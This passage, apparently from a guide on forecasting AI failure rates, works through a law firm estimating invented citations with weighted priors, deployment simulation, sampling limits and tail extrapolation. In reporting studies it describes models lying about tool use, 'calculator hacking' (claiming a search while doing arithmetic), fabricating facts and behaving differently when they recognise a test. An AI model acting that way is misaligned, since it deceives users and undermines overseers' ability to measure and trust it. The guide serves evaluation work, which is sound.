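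The record of human lawyers has the same gap, because it contains no brief whose author produced citations by predicting text. Adjusting for experience, workload or type of case would not fill that gap. Forecasters can partly address it by looking at people who face weaker sanctions, which shows how the rate changes as one restraint weakens but not what happens when every restraint is gone.

FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), draft guidance from the US drug regulator, lists further differences to look for, including how each study defined and measured its outcome, how recent the data are, and what has changed since. Differences in definition are a particular problem for AI. For example, the published hallucination rates for legal research tools count other errors as well as invented cases, so they are too high to use as a base rate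 for invented cases.

The FDA also wants companies to set their criteria for including studies before they search for them, because otherwise they may favour studies with convenient results, even unintentionally. A forecaster faces the same temptation when one class has a failure rate of 0.02 percent and another has a rate of 6 percent. Forecasters can reduce this risk by writing down what would make a class relevant before they look at its failure rate.

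### Step 3: Decide how much the human record counts

Suppose a company has tested a drug on thousands of adults and a few dozen children. Ignoring the adult results would waste evidence about how the drug works in children. But if each adult counted as much as each child, the adult results would determine the conclusion regardless of how the children responded. The FDA therefore says that companies often need to give the adult results less weight.

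One way to do this is a discounted prior, which statisticians call a power prior. According to Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *From priors to performance*, Ibrahim and Chen proposed it in 2000. For failure rates it comes down to simple arithmetic. If people failed h times in H cases and the AI system failed k times in n cases, then

estimated failure rate = (w × h + k) / (w × H + n)

The weight, w, ranges from 0, where the human record is ignored, to 1, where a human case counts as much as an AI case. The human record as a whole counts as w × H AI cases.

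Suppose the firm's lawyers invented 2 citations in 10,000. Someone then looks up 100 of the AI system's citations and finds that 6 are invented. With w = 1, the estimate is

(2 + 6) / (10,000 + 100) = 0.08 percent

With w = 0.001, it is

(0.002 + 6) / (10 + 100) = 5.5 percent

The same evidence gives estimates that differ by a factor of almost 70, so the weight matters more than anything else in the calculation.

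Choosing the weight means judging how far people and the AI system fail for the same reasons. The FDA's reviewers made this kind of judgement about two diabetes drugs. They accepted evidence from adults because type 2 diabetes has a similar mechanism in children, even though it progresses differently.

A law firm can ask the same question about each kind of failure. If a database is slow to record that a higher court has overturned a decision, a lawyer and an AI system that both rely on it will both cite the decision, so lawyers' past error rate deserves substantial weight. For invented cases, that rate should get close to zero weight, because what restrains lawyers from inventing cases does not restrain the system in the same way. A single weight for all errors would be too low for overturned decisions or too high for invented cases.

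Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derived a formula for the best weight. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, it is

w = 1 / (1 + 2 × H × D)

where D measures how far apart the two failure rates are. If p is the human rate and q is the AI system's,

D = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If the lawyers' rate is 0.02 percent and the AI system's is 6 percent, D is about 0.06 and the best weight is about 0.0008, so the 10,000 human cases count as about 8. Collecting more human cases would hardly help, because the best weight would shrink and even a million would count as about 8. If the AI system's rate were 0.1 percent, the 10,000 cases would count as about 950.

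The formula requires the AI system's failure rate, which is what the firm is trying to find out. Reznik replies that a rough guess is enough. A weight twice as large as the best one makes predictions only slightly worse, and an estimate of D within a factor of ten of the true value is usually good enough. But full weight can make predictions much worse. In one of Reznik's examples, an event happened in 30 percent of 1,000 old cases and in 50 percent of new ones. Counting the old cases in full gave predictions a total penalty of 67.4, compared with 3.2 at the best weight. Reznik concludes that using a large, mismatched record at full weight is far worse than using no record at all.

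Of the 218 methods that Wang and colleagues found, 164 adjust the weight given to old results according to how well they agree with the new ones, and only 20 fix it in advance. Automatic adjustment protects against an obvious mismatch. For example, six invented citations in 100 would be almost impossible at the lawyers' rate, so an adaptive method would give the lawyers' record almost no weight.

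A small test does less to correct a mistaken base rate when it finds no errors. Suppose a forecaster thinks a system is equally likely to invent 0.02 percent of citations, as human experts do, or 1 percent. If the forecaster checks 100 citations and all are real, the probability of the lower rate rises only from 50 to 73 percent, because a system with the higher rate would still pass the test 37 percent of the time.

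The simple formula can also give an implausible estimate when a test finds no failures. With 100 cases and a weight of zero, it puts the failure rate at exactly zero. Reznik's version adds half a failure to the numerator and one case to the denominator, which gives 0.5/101, or about 0.5 percent.

**Using several classes.** The formula also works with more than one reference class, as long as each has its own weight. Suppose the previous model invented 15 of 500 citations, and the firm gives that record a weight of 0.2. It then counts as 3 failures in 100 cases. Adding it to the lawyers' record at 0.001 and the new system's own results gives

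(0.002 + 3 + 6) / (10 + 100 + 100) = 4.3 percent

The firm can keep these weights fixed as it tests more citations, because the lawyers' record makes up a shrinking share of the cases behind the estimate. With a weight of 0.001, that record counts for 10 of the 110 cases after 100 AI citations, and 10 of 1,010 after 1,000. But if the vendor keeps changing the system, the system's older results become less relevant and need a lower weight too.

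**Reporting the result.** Since two reasonable people may choose different weights, the firm should report a range. The FDA asks for the same thing, along with a weight fixed in advance. With 5,000 citations a month and a 50 percent escape rate, the results are:

| Weight | Human record counts as | Estimated failure rate | Undetected inventions a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 cases | 6.0% | 150 |
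| 0.001 | 10 cases | 5.5% | 136 |
| 0.01 | 100 cases | 3.0% | 75 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 cases | 0.56% | 14 |
| 1 | 10,000 cases | 0.08% | 2 |

The firm can still use a range this wide, because it only needs to know whether the variation would change a decision. Medical statisticians check this with a tipping-point analysis, which *Efficient Prior Sensitivity and Tipping-point Analysis for Medical Research* (2025) describes as trying a series of settings and noting where the conclusion changes. Suppose the firm would hire a citation checker if it expected more than 25 undetected inventions a month. The forecast falls below 25 only when the weight is above about 0.05. A partner who opposes the hire must therefore believe that about 20 of the lawyers' citations reveal at least as much about the AI system as one of its own, which few partners would defend.

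### Step 4: Get estimates for each part before testing

The people who know a firm's exposure are seldom the people who know how AI systems fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop, lists three possible sources of estimates: experts in the field, experts in forecasting, and AI models playing the part of experts. Participants worried that few people understand both AI development and the field at risk. Splitting the forecast makes this less of a problem, since nobody has to estimate everything:

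| Part | Question | Whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | How many citations will the system draft each month, and for what kinds of case? | Lawyers who will use it |
| Failure rate | Of 1,000 citations, how many will it invent? | People who have tested this system or a similar one |
| Escape rate | Of 100 citations that it invents, how many will get past the checks? | The staff who check briefs, together with people who have seen the system's inventions |
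| Severity | What does one undetected invention cost? | Senior lawyers and the firm's insurer |

Murray and colleagues used an established procedure to get such estimates for ransomware attacks on small businesses. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each part of the risk, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, their confidence that the truth lay between them, and their written reasons. After discussing their answers in an online workshop, the experts made a second round of estimates on their own. The process took a lot of time because each expert had to consider up to ten parts of the risk at five levels of AI ability, or up to 50 estimates.

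The researchers also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different cybersecurity experts and answer the same questions. Its estimates of probabilities, such as the chance that a step in an attack succeeds, were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70 percent lower. These differences multiplied, so in some comparisons the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the model's.

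Nobody knows which estimates were closer to the truth, since there was no outcome to compare them with. But the breakdown showed where the people and the model disagreed. They agreed fairly well on the probabilities, which someone who saw only the two totals might have missed.

The human experts also disagreed with one another most about quantities. This qualifies the idea that experts know exposure and severity well. They are reliable about exposure only when they have records of it and the AI system will not change it much. A law firm can count its own citations, but a cybersecurity expert has to guess how many criminals will take up ransomware once AI makes it easier.

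Writing down an estimate for each part also makes mistakes easier to spot. One expert gave a figure only a third as large as the one for attackers without AI, apparently because they overlooked that baseline. Another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability. The experts' ranges also varied in quality. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wide range, but some did this much more consistently than others.

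Simulated experts cost little, but a firm should be careful about treating five of them as five independent opinions. Claude's simulated experts disagreed with one another less than the people did, which could mean that they had good reason to be more certain or that one model was repeating itself. There is also no standard correction for their bias. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) compared AI estimates with those of human panels on a different question, the chance that someone with AI help could develop malware. Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher risks than the people did, with an average gap of 12.8 percentage points from one panel.

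Experts should record and date all their estimates before anyone tests the system, so that hindsight cannot affect them. They should also record the failure rate and the escape rate separately, because errors in the two can cancel out and leave the total correct. An expert who predicts a 4 percent failure rate and a 25 percent escape rate will forecast 50 undetected inventions a month. If the true figures are 2 and 50 percent, the total will be right, but the firm may spend its money on a better AI system when it most needs better checks.

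### Do models inherit human error rates?

For some failures, the human record deserves more weight than step 3 gives it, because language models learn from text that people wrote. If many articles repeat the same misreading of a statute, a junior lawyer and a model may both repeat it. When models answered school questions incorrectly, they chose the students' most common wrong answer more often than chance would predict.

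Several studies have measured how much the errors of people and models overlap. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.41 between human and model errors on questions about AI safety, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means people and models are right and wrong on exactly the same items. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, also found a positive correlation when people and models predicted real events and the results of social science experiments. Knowing which questions people get wrong therefore gives some information about which ones a model will get wrong.

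Knowing which citations people find difficult helps more in predicting which ones a model will invent than in predicting how many. People and a model may have difficulty with the same citations, but people may invent one in 5,000 while the model invents one in 50. The rate of invented cases in models' training text is also a poor guide, because such cases were rare until language models began to produce them.

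Models also share more errors with one another than with people. In the AI safety study, the correlation between two models was 0.60. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. If human rates get some weight in a forecast because models learned from human text, the records of other models should get more.

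### Can different errors make a team safer?

Another objection is that AI systems can be useful precisely because they fail differently from people. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026), Radpour argues that testing AI systems in isolation is misleading about safety, because many will work alongside people. Radpour is responding to a study that called current models unsafe for laboratories, partly because none identified more than 70 percent of hazards. He argues that such a model could still be valuable as a second check, because it does not get tired or stop noticing a danger after months of routine.

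Suppose a researcher notices 80 percent of hazards and an AI system notices 70 percent. If their errors are independent, both will miss

0.2 × 0.3 = 6 percent

of hazards, compared with 20 percent for the researcher alone. For a tired researcher who notices only half, the share missed falls from 50 to 15 percent. Radpour also cites medical research in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 percent.

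The argument is sound within its limits, but it does not justify using the human prior, because it depends on the AI system failing differently from people. Its value also depends on who drafts and who checks. When an AI system checks a lawyer's draft, its unfamiliar way of working may help it notice what the lawyer overlooked, which lowers the escape rate. If the lawyer checks the system's draft instead, the lawyer has to catch unfamiliar errors, and the escape rate rises.

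The size of the benefit depends on how independent the errors really are. If r is the correlation between the researcher's misses and the system's, the share that both miss is

0.2 × 0.3 + r × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7)

With r = 0.3 this is 11.5 percent, and with r = 0.41, from the AI safety study, it is 13.5 percent. Both are better than 20 percent, but about twice what independence would give.

In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) showed 136 members of the public and four AI models photographs of the kind people submit in civil disputes, such as damaged goods and receipts, along with AI-generated imitations. The people's correct answers correlated with each model's at only 0.26 to 0.34, while the models' correlated with one another's at 0.66 to 0.84. All four models missed the same 38.8 percent of the fakes. If their errors had been independent, all four would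 have missed only 9.9 percent. A person's judgment therefore adds more to a model's than another model's does.

The Colombian law study found the same weakness in groups of models. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent. A firm that has one AI system check another's citations should not multiply their miss rates as if the systems' errors were independent.

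Radpour's calculation also assumes that someone acts on every warning, whether it comes from the person or the AI system. In a laboratory, a false alarm usually wastes a few minutes, and Radpour treats it as a minor nuisance. In court, it can be serious. People in Tan and colleagues' experiment called 35.8 percent of the genuine photographs fake, while the models called none of them fake. A court that rejected every photograph that either a person or a model doubted would catch more fakes, but it would also reject more than a third of the genuine photographs.

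People may not combine the two sources well in practice, either. Radpour warns that the most dangerous situation is when people defer to an AI system uncritically, because they then repeat its errors. In the AI safety study, someone who always knew whether to believe the person or the model would have scored more than ten points above either. But when people received AI help, their accuracy changed by only a few points, sometimes for the worse. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows mathematically that a more capable AI system can make a team less accurate if the person misjudges how much its evidence overlaps with their own or how far to trust it. The radiologists who counted the same X-ray evidence twice made this kind of mistake.

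A firm that wants to count on independent errors can put that assumption into the escape rate, where others can challenge it. Its experts also need to estimate what share of the failures missed by the first checker the second will catch. If the second checker catches 70 percent of all failures but only 40 percent of those the first one missed, the forecast should use 40 percent.

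## Measuring failure rates instead of inferring them

The law firm had checked only 100 of the AI system's citations, so its estimate ranged from 0.08 to 6 percent, depending on how much weight it gave its lawyers' record. If it checked 10,000 and found 600 invented citations, the range would narrow to between 3 and 6 percent. With enough checks, the rate borrowed from the lawyers hardly affects the estimate, provided that the firm counts failures on the right tasks and knows how much it can conclude from its sample.

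### Replaying real conversations with a new model

A firm that is thinking of switching to a new model can't yet observe it at work, but it may have a record of what its staff asked the old one. OpenAI has built a forecasting method on records of this kind. The company announced in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that it had started using the method before releases. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

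1. Take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation only up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of these replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Write fixed grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and have an AI grader count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
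5. After the release, apply the same grading instructions to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use, in GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The forecasts for the first two models were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its final forecasts after the release but before looking at the results.

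Across these 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a log scale, where a rise from 1 to 10 counts the same as a rise from 10 to 100. However, forecasts could correlate well with the results even if many of them were wrong by a factor of two, because some kinds of misbehaviour were more than 80 times as common as others.

Predicting changes in failure rates is harder. For nine kinds of disallowed content, OpenAI could compare the simulation with its "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between releases, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92 percent). The Challenging Prompts did so in 7 of 13 (54 percent), which is about chance. Three of their six misses were for extremist content, which they had not elicited from any of the models, so they could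 not show a change.

### When the previous model's record does as well

The simulation had more trouble with a simpler rival, the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had. It scored better than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66, so the test gave no support to the claim that simulation predicts better). These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

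| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses a web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for its rate was too low by a factor of 21. GPT-5.2's rate, used as the forecast, would have been too low by a factor of about 3.

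To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in conversations from its own release. The users' messages came from the right period, so any remaining error had to come from differences between the test environment and the real product. These differences explained most of the largest errors, and without them the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that their software for generating replies differed from the product's, and say they have since fixed this.

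The simulation was most useful when behaviour changed. It predicted the new rate better than the previous model's rate did in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. The previous model in the same deployment is therefore a strong reference class until something new appears. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so a forecaster with only GPT-5's record would have had no reason to include it. According to Williams and colleagues, their audit of simulated replies would have found it before release. This is only one case, and a fairly common behaviour, but it suggests that a firm can start from the old model's record when forecasting known failures and replay old requests to look for new ones.

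A law firm could give the new system 500 requests that its lawyers sent to the old one and look up every citation in the replies. The firm should test the system with the same databases and standing instructions that the lawyers will use, since mismatches of this kind between testing and actual use caused OpenAI's worst forecasts.

Tasks that involve acting on other systems are harder to replay. An unreleased agent that could delete files or send messages during the test might do the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second AI model simulate the tools' responses in coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A third model then tried to tell the real continuation of a session from the simulated one. At first it chose wrongly only 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, almost the 50 percent expected from guessing, once the simulating model had the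 original session, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

Outsiders without private records can use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent conversations. In a related analysis, OpenAI found that 95 percent of predictions from WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Such estimates are accurate enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but often too rough for deciding how many people should check citations.

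### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the firm looks up 1,000 citations and finds that all of them are real. The failure rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is p and the citations are independent, the chance of finding no failures in n citations is

(1 − p)ⁿ

This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. After 1,000 citations with no inventions, the firm can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.3 percent. At 5,000 citations a month, that could still mean up to 15 invented citations a month. To show with the same confidence that the system invents citations no more often than the firm's lawyers, whose rate is 0.02 percent, the firm would need 15,000 citations with no inventions.

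If the test finds failures, the range of plausible failure rates is wide unless the sample is large. If six of 100 citations are fabricated, for example, that is compatible with a true rate from about 2 to 13 percent.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the checker notices every failure. Williams and colleagues audited roughly 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They made the weaker assumption that the audit would catch any new kind that occurred at least ten times, and they also assumed that there were no more than ten new kinds. On those assumptions, new misbehaviour occurred in at most about 0.003 percent of conversations. The 3/n rule would have given a limit almost seven times lower. Even at 0.003 percent, a billion conversations would contain 30,000 failures.

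### Why 1,000 outputs may count as 39

It takes time to write 1,000 different test prompts, so a tester may write 20 and generate 50 outputs from each. Those outputs are not independent. A model that knows the relevant court decisions may answer a prompt correctly all 50 times, while a model that doesn't may invent something almost every time. If r is the correlation between outputs from the same prompt, a rough estimate of how many independent outputs the test is worth is

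total outputs / (1 + (outputs per prompt − 1) × r)

With r = 0.5, the test is worth 1,000/25.5, or about 39 independent outputs. If it finds no failures, the upper limit is 3/39, or 7.7 percent, instead of 0.3 percent. More outputs from the same 20 prompts hardly help:

| Prompts | Outputs per prompt | Worth in independent outputs | Upper limit after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
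| 200 | 5 | 333 | 0.9% |
| 20 | 50 | 39 | 7.7% |
| 20 | 500 | 40 | 7.5% |

A test without failures gives no information about r, so the tester has to take r from an earlier test in which the system failed. The 0.5 here is only an illustration.

Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, measured how often copies of one model make the same mistake. They gave language models a record of the opening of a card game, Hanabi, in which each player followed one of two conventions for giving hints. The models had to infer each player's convention, and each model answered four times. These results are for players whose convention the record gave some evidence about:

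| | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One copy is wrong | 32% | 11% |
| If one copy is wrong, the other three are too | 41% | 78% |
| Three copies are all wrong | 16% | 9% |
| Three copies would all be wrong if independent | 3.4% | 0.15% |
| Independent copies that three are worth | 1.64 | 1.11 |

Opus made far fewer mistakes, but its copies shared most of them, so asking it three times and comparing the answers would have added almost nothing. In a further test, Opus used 13 times as much text per answer at its maximum effort setting and was no more accurate on these players. Combining different Claude models helped a little. Three models, each less accurate than Opus, were all wrong together 7.5 percent of the time.

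People share mistakes too. Three participants in a forecasting tournament were all wrong 2.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent, and three people labelling pictures were all wrong 39 times as often. For Opus, in a card game, the ratio was about 60. That result may not carry over to legal research, but a manager who is used to ten lawyers with different blind spots should not expect the same variety from ten copies of one model.

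### Why one run per task is not enough either

Copies of a model share many errors, but they don't behave identically. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, even though the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness wherever the model allowed it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, much less than accuracy did.

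Suppose two systems each fail 20 percent of attempts. The first always fails the same 20 tasks out of 100, and the second has a 20 percent chance of failing any task on each attempt. A test that runs each task once will give both about the same score. Users of the first system can learn which tasks to avoid. Users of the second may see a task work on Monday and fail on Tuesday, so they can't infer much about the next attempt from one success.

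An evaluator on a fixed budget should use many different tasks to estimate the overall failure rate, then repeat some of them to see whether the same tasks fail every time or only sometimes. Some of the repeats should reword the request, because Rabanser and colleagues found that many models coped well with broken tools but were sensitive to harmless rewording of instructions.

Measuring rare failures takes many more repeats. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 313 requests that they should refuse. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully when sampled once per request, and 74 percent harmfully at least once when sampled 10,000 times per request.

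### Extrapolating to failures that no test has produced

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that deployment simulation becomes less informative as failures become rarer. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to learn from tests in which nothing goes wrong. Each query has some probability of causing a failure, even if the model handles it correctly on the first attempt. A tester can estimate this probability by sampling many outputs, or sometimes by reading it from the model's internal calculations. The method uses the ten queries with the highest failure probabilities to predict the highest probability in a much larger set.

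Let p be the failure probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. The method assumes that −ln p shrinks by the same proportion each time n grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has a failure probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. Between these two points, −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, which is a third. Continuing the pattern gives

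| One query in | −ln p | Failure probability | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% | measured |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% | forecast |

Sampling one output from each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found no failures. Yet the forecast is that 100,000 queries will include one that causes a failure in about 1 of every 60 attempts.

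Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on Claude models and dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability, compared with 72 percent across a wider range of test sizes. The study extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, and many commercial systems would need a much larger extrapolation.

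The method did worse in a later test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to real user messages marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that any message in a larger set would get a reply beginning with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all 11 models. In one of the worse cases, a forecast from 250 messages was about 60 times too low for a set of 2,050, only about eight times as many.

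Schwarzer and Niekum identify two assumptions that can fail: that the highest probabilities follow a straight line on the method's scale, and that the test includes any rare kind of query that causes most of the failures. Suppose one legal request in 5,000 concerns a small court that the system knows nothing about, and the system always invents a decision. A test of 1,000 requests has an 82 percent chance of containing no such request, while 100,000 real requests will contain about 20. A line drawn through the other requests will not predict those failures. A lawyer who knows from experience that such requests arrive can deliberately add them to the test.

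Most other approaches require more access than a customer has. Schwarzer and Niekum retrained small models so that their worst failures became easier to forecast. Angell and colleagues altered a model so that it misbehaved more often, then corrected for the change by weighting each output by how likely the original model was to produce it. This let them estimate a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 outputs. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately producing many severe failures may itself be dangerous.

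### Failures that users don't report

Many organizations count complaints because this costs almost nothing. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had an AI model look for failures in 100,000 WildChat conversations. It found failures in 63 percent of them. In 79 percent of those failures, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. Of the rest, 12 percent of all failures were visible and 9 percent were mixed.

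Most of the conversations contained only one user message, so the user had no later message in which to complain. In longer conversations, the share of failures that were invisible fell to 50 percent. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answer 2,000 of the messages from single-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7 percent to under 10 percent, but most of the failures were still invisible.

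Complaints can also mislead a firm about where its system fails. Visible failures were especially associated with software development, where users often find out quickly that the code doesn't work. A user who gets a confident false answer about history may believe it. If programmers report half of their system's failures and lawyers report a tenth, 50 complaints from programmers mean 100 failures, while 20 from lawyers mean 200.

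A firm can measure its failure rate by checking a random sample of outputs, whether or not anyone complained about them. If an AI grader does the checking, people should review some of the outputs it passed as well as some it flagged. Suppose a grader catches 80 percent of failures and wrongly flags 1 percent of good outputs. If the true failure rate is 0.1 percent, the grader will flag about 1.1 percent of outputs, and a firm that counts every flag as a failure will estimate a rate about 11 times the true one.

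### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently when something in its input resembles a test. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9 to 100 percent of the runs from each group of conventional tests as tests, along with 5.4 percent of real conversations. Obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions, seemed to account for most of its correct answers. It classified 5.1 percent of simulated deployments as tests, almost the same as for real conversations.

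A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so while working on a task. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated in 1.2 percent of runs in one group of tests for misaligned behaviour and 26.8 percent in another, compared with 0.018 percent of real conversations. Being tested may still affect a model's behaviour when its reasoning doesn't mention the test.

Suppose a model never fails on tasks it classifies as tests and fails on 10 percent of all other tasks. If it classifies 80 percent of test tasks and 5 percent of real tasks as tests, its failure rate will be 2 percent in testing and 9.5 percent in use. A larger test would only measure the 2 percent more precisely. The remedy is to test the model on real requests in a realistic setting, and to compare the result with its failure rate on a random sample of real work once it is in use.

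### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score, which measures squared gaps, works badly for rare failures. On the GPT-5.4 forecasts, squared gaps would make the error on fabricated facts look 34 times worse than the error on calculator hacking, even though the fabricated facts forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.5 and the calculator hacking forecast by a factor of 21.

Williams and colleagues reported the factor by which each forecast was wrong, because that determines how many failures a company will have to deal with. For their formal comparison they used a log score, which measures how surprising the results would be if the forecast were true. If someone forecasts a rate of p and the system fails k times in n cases, the penalty is

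−[k × ln(p) + (n − k) × ln(1 − p)]

Suppose one partner forecasts that the system will invent 0.5 percent of citations and another forecasts 5 percent. The firm checks 200 citations and finds that 8 are invented, a rate of 4 percent. Under logarithmic scoring, the first partner's penalty is 43.3 and the second's is 33.8. The second is close to the lowest possible penalty, 33.6, which a forecast of exactly 4 percent would have received.

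Common failures still count more when a firm averages the log score over several kinds of failure. Fabricated facts worsened the score of OpenAI's simulation more than calculator hacking did, because they were about nine times as common. A firm should report the factor for each kind of failure alongside the average.

A test of a forecasting method should include a simple rival forecast, such as the previous model's rate. Without that comparison, OpenAI's correlation of 0.91 would have looked like a clear success. The rival forecast must also be based on accurate records. The researchers' registered plan gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the simulation look better than it was until they corrected the figure.

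### When to measure again

A firm should measure failure rates again when a new model version is released, but rates can also change while the model's name stays the same. In OpenAI's data, the rate for a typical category varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models. Updates to the standing instructions, which a user would not see, may have caused some of this variation. The firm should therefore also repeat its measurement when the vendor changes the instructions or tools, and when its own staff start using the system for a different kind of work.

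Longer tasks can also bring new failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company had trained for long-running work and given to a limited number of its own staff. The model failed in ways existing tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring before restoring limited use. As with cheating on software tests, a failure rate measured on short tasks may not hold for long ones.

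Between these occasions, a small regular sample can catch unannounced changes. Suppose the firm's system normally invents 2 percent of citations, and each month someone looks up 100 citations from different briefs and raises an alarm if 5 or more are invented. If the rate rises to 6 percent, there will be an alarm in about 72 percent of months, so the firm will probably notice within a month or two. If the rate stays at 2 percent, there will be a false alarm roughly once every 20 months.
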